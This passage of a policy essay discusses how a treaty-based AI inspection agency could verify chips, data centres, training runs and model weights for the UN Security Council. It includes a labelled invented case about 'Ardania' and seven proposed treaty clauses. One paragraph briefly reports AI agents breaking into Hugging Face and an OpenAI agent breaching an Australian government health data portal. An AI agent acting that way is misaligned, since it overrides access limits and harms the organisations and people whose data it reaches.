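The AI agency's Executive Council would lack the Security Council's power to bind states outside the treaty. The OPCW's members relied on that power in 2013, before Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. To enter a data centre in a country outside an AI treaty, inspectors would need either that country's consent or an order from the Security Council. The proposals rely on trade pressure to get consent, which may well work, but it would be prudent to prepare for a request from the Security Council too.

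### Chips, data centres, training runs and weights

The inspectors in Iraq and Syria dealt mostly with items they could weigh and test chemically. An AI agency would have four different kinds of object to examine.

| Object | What inspectors could establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many there are, where they are and who made them | Small numbers are easy to hide |
| Data centres | How much power they draw and who rents them | Ordinary business runs in the same building |
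| Training runs, in which a model learns from data | Their size and date | A finished run may leave only records behind |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Whether a certain file is on a certain machine | Nobody can prove that no other copy exists |

Chips are the most promising thing for an agency to track. According to Belfield, the specialised goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A registry that starts at the factory could therefore be more complete than anything the IAEA had for centrifuge parts in 1991. Scher and colleagues would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in a cupboard. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding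 them would take informers, customs records and intelligence services.

Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. They hope for tamper-resistant devices on the chips. Until those exist, they would give inspectors continuing physical access, which is closer to the IAEA's permanent presence at Yongbyon than to a visit.

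A more basic problem is that software leaves no physical residue for inspectors to test. In North Korea and after the Khan Shaykhun attack, investigators could check a government's story against laboratory samples that the government had not been able to alter. Someone who trains a model in secret can edit the logs, and inspectors who arrive afterwards would have to work from electricity bills, chip records and interviews. They would depend more on intelligence from governments than earlier inspectors did and have fewer ways of finding out when it was wrong.

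Inspecting AI could also expose more secrets than inspecting Iraq's centrifuge workshop. An inspector who walked through the workshop could learn something about the design, but one with a copy of a model's weights would have the product itself. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement. Belfield, citing a RAND scale of security levels, writes that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of five levels, the one meant to stop organised cybercriminals. An agency that kept copies of models for analysis would also be a tempting target for thieves. Some of the machines may also do military work, since the same chips can be used to plan delivery routes or select military targets.

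The location of a data centre may be a poor guide to who is responsible for what happens inside it. A company in one country can own a centre in a second and rent it to a customer in a third. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. A Council order to the host government might be useless if the customer holds the logs.

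Any limit on the size of a training run would also become outdated quickly, which has not happened with the definition of highly enriched uranium. If a Council resolution set a number, it could be out of date before the first inspection ended. Training runs are usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Belfield treats 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, and says it should rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. Scher and colleagues would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one hundredth of that. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times their limit. They also warn that better methods will let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold rather than raise it.

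The greatest difference is who would face inspection. Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Libya had no Security Council veto, but the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which each have one. In 2026, agents using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If Australia had wanted the Council to send inspectors to OpenAI, the United States could have blocked the inspection by itself.

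Nuclear inspection is also unequal, since the five permanent members kept their weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons, so the Council and the inspectors shared an aim. The most capable and perhaps most dangerous AI systems are in countries that can veto Council action against them. Chemical weapons offer a better precedent. The United States and Russia had the largest declared stockpiles, and OPCW inspectors verified their destruction under the Chemical Weapons Convention without an order from the Council. An AI agency would likewise need a treaty ratified by both the United States and China to get access to their data centres.

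### An invented case

The following case is invented, including the country, the numbers and the clauses that come after it.

It is 2032. An AI treaty has been in force for three years and has 110 members, including all five permanent members of the Council. Its agency has a Board of 35 governments, a Director General and inspectors who check the data centres that members declare. Large training runs need the agency's approval. Ardania, a small country with cheap hydroelectric power, never joined. A foreign company rents a data centre there with 40,000 advanced chips.

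In March a permanent member shows the Council electricity records and intercepted messages that, it says, point to an enormous training run without approval. That country is home to a competitor of the company in Ardania. The other permanent members have doubts, but none wants to veto an inspection and then be blamed for a disaster. Under Chapter VII, the Council requires Ardania to admit inspectors and asks the agency to send them and to report "until the questions arising from the inspection are resolved".

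The inspectors find 31,000 chips. Ardania says the company returned the other 9,000 to a leasing firm abroad. The logs show no run above the treaty's limit, but 41 days of logs are missing. The company blames a failed storage system. The Director General reports that her staff can neither confirm nor exclude a prohibited run. A small team stays to watch the chips.

A year later the Director General reports that the leasing firm's papers account for the 9,000 chips and that nobody will ever recover the logs. Two permanent members write to her that the questions are as resolved as they can be, so the mandate has ended. The other three reply that the questions remain unresolved even if nobody can answer them. Ardania agrees with the first two and tells the inspectors to leave within a week. Either side can veto a resolution to settle the matter, so the Director General will be siding with some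 permanent members against others whether or not she withdraws her staff.

### Seven clauses

Drafters could have given her some help in advance by writing terms into the treaty, and into the agency's relationship agreement with the UN so that the UN accepted them too.

> 1. The agency shall begin a task for the Security Council only after a majority of the Board has approved it. The Board shall vote within seven days of the request.

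The clause follows the precedents of Syria in 2013 and Iran in 2015, when the agencies' governing bodies voted on the tasks, rather than that of Iraq, where Blix began work before the IAEA Board had met. Once the Board has approved a task, the Director General can tell the two permanent members that their dispute is with the governments that voted for it. The agency's relationship agreement with the UN would need matching wording, because the IAEA's agreement leaves unclear whether its Board may refuse a task.

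Seven days is long enough, though, for evidence to disappear. A company can delete a log or send a model abroad in an afternoon, whereas the buildings at Al Atheer stayed where they were while diplomats talked. The Council could order Ardania to preserve everything while the Board deliberates, but nobody would be on site to see whether it obeyed. This is a real drawback, but probably an acceptable one, since inspectors would need some days to assemble and travel anyway.

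> 2. The Board's decision shall name the site and the question that inspectors are to answer. The Director General alone may add further sites, and only to answer that question.

Experience in Iraq suggests this clause. The mandate there was open-ended, and UNSCOM designated the undeclared sites to be inspected. A narrow question protects the company in Ardania from a general survey of its methods, which would be useful to its rival. It also prevents the government that supplied the tip from choosing the sites. The OPCW's Director-General had some discretion over which sites to inspect in Syria.

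However, inspectors have tended to find the important things by accident or by following a trail. If a resolution had limited the IAEA in 1991 to the sites Iraq declared, the agency would have missed the calutrons. The Director General's power to add sites partly answers this objection, but it does not help with the 9,000 chips, which are in a third country that the Council's order to Ardania does not bind.

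> 3. The Director General shall send each report to the Board and the Security Council at the same time. Reports shall state what inspectors found, how confident they are and where they disagree. Reports shall not state whether a government has complied with a Council resolution.

The parallel reports follow the Iran case, and the ban on verdicts follows Blix's practice in Iraq. The wording on disagreement responds to the leaked OPCW assessment on Douma. If an engineer on the Ardania team thinks the storage failure looks staged, it is better for governments to learn this from the report than from a leak to the press.

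If the agency gives no verdict, a government that wants to act will reach its own. ElBaradei's findings did not stop the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and a formal finding of compliance is unlikely to have stopped it either. The clause would also make little difference in a clear case, since a measurement of three times the legal limit is effectively a finding of violation. It matters in a case like Ardania's, where nobody knows whether there was a violation.

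> 4. A government that supplies information for a task shall declare any developer in its territory that competes with the one under inspection. The agency shall test the information where it can. It shall share what inspectors learn only through its reports, and inspectors shall not remove a copy of any model.

The limit on sharing is a response to Kay's briefings for American and British analysts in Bahrain. In an AI case, the people briefed might include officials who talk every week to a rival of the inspected company. The forged Niger documents illustrate the need for the duty to test information.

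Intelligence services that get no feedback may repeat their mistakes, as Kay warned, and may also share less. Staffing would also be difficult, because people who have run a very large training run mostly work for a handful of companies, many of them in the country that made the accusation. Kay's case for taking weapons specialists to Iraq applies equally to these people. The agency could hire them on long contracts and bar them for some years from returning to a competitor, but it would have to pay them extremely well.

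> 5. The agency shall keep a separate account for each task and shall send inspectors only once the account can fund the task's first six months. No government may supply more than a quarter of the money, and no AI developer may supply any.

Under the clause, the agency would not start work without a budget, as the Action Team did, or rely on interested donors, as the monitoring of the Iran deal did. The ban on company money would be stricter than WAICO's founding agreement, which allows contributions from corporations and individuals if its governing council approves them and they do not distort its work.

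This clause is the one a hostile government could most easily use against the agency. Any member that disliked the Ardania task could keep the inspectors from travelling by paying late. The agency could not count on UN money either, as the International Criminal Court found. A standing reserve, funded before any specific need arises, would be safer than a collection for each case, but persuading finance ministries to pay for unknown emergencies would be hard.

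> 6. The Board's approval shall lapse after twelve months unless the Board renews it. If members of the Security Council disagree about whether a resolution is in force, the agency shall follow the Board's decision and state in its reports that it takes no position on the disagreement.

The dispute over the Council's old resolutions on Iran is the obvious model, and the clause would have given IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi the disclaimer that his reports lacked. No single government could block a renewal the way Russia blocked the renewal of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria.

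In Ardania's case, the Board can renew its approval under the clause, so the Director General knows what her staff should do, but the Board cannot compel Ardania to admit inspectors. Ardania never joined the treaty, so its only duty to admit them comes from the Council's resolution, which is in dispute. The IAEA could fall back on safeguards agreements in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, but Ardania has no comparable agreement.

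A fixed term also gives the inspected state a reason to stall until the term ends. If the Board votes to leave, three permanent members will accuse it of abandoning a mandate that is still in force. The treaty could let the agency, with the General Assembly's authorisation, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, including on its relations with the UN, which the World Bank cannot ask about. The opinion would take many months and would not bind anyone, but it would give the Director General a stronger authority to cite than letters from five ambassadors.

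> 7. The agency shall staff tasks from a separate roster. It shall not cancel or postpone an inspection in a member state because of a task.

The OPCW delayed or cancelled routine activities while its staff were in Syria. An AI agency's routine inspections would include the data centres in the United States and China, where the largest training runs take place. A permanent member that wanted fewer inspections at home could keep the agency busy in Ardania, and nobody could prove that this was its purpose.

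The roster would be expensive, and an absolute rule looks foolish in a true emergency. Perhaps the Board should be able to suspend it for a few weeks by a two-thirds vote. The clause cannot make the Council fair. The Council will order inspections of countries like Ardania and never of the permanent member that accused it. Governments without a veto might reasonably conclude that the agency's independence, however well drafted, serves to make selective enforcement look respectable. The best available answer is to let the agency accept tasks abroad only while its inspectors have full access in all five permanent members. Ardania could then at least see that its accuser's machines were open to the same inspectors. Such a rule would let any permanent member stop every task by denying inspectors access, though it would have to break the treaty in public to do so.

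### If the Council goes elsewhere

If the Council does not want to accept these terms, it can create its own inspection body, as it did twice for Iraq, and give it whatever mandate it chooses. This would appeal to the permanent members that wanted quick action in Ardania, because they would avoid the Board vote, the cap on donations and the rule about competitors.

The Council needs nine votes and no veto to create its own inspection body, the same as it needs to ask a treaty agency to do the work. Creating a body would also take longer, as the IAEA's head start over UNSCOM in 1991 suggests. An AI agency would have a similar advantage if it had trained inspectors, a chip registry and tested equipment that nobody else could assemble in a month. If it were mainly a forum for technical standards, the Council would have little reason to accept its conditions. The Council could instead borrow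 specialists from the national institutes that already test AI models, but those specialists would be under instructions from their governments.

The agency might even be better off if the Council did the most coercive work itself. If a Council inspection body for Ardania failed or became notorious, the treaty's ordinary inspections could continue, just as the IAEA's safeguards agreement with Iraq outlived UNMOVIC. But inspected governments may not distinguish between the two bodies. An AI agency that lent the Council's body its staff or chip records could lose access because of that body's disputes, as the IAEA did in Iraq in 1998.

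Belfield's chip treaty would also offer a route that avoids the Council. Ardania could not replace its ageing chips unless the agency certified its regulation, so it might decide to join, as Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under a different kind of pressure. Inspectors would then have a right of entry that disagreement in the Council could not cancel. Whether Ardania was treated fairly would depend on the governments that control the chip supply, which could well include the government that accused it.
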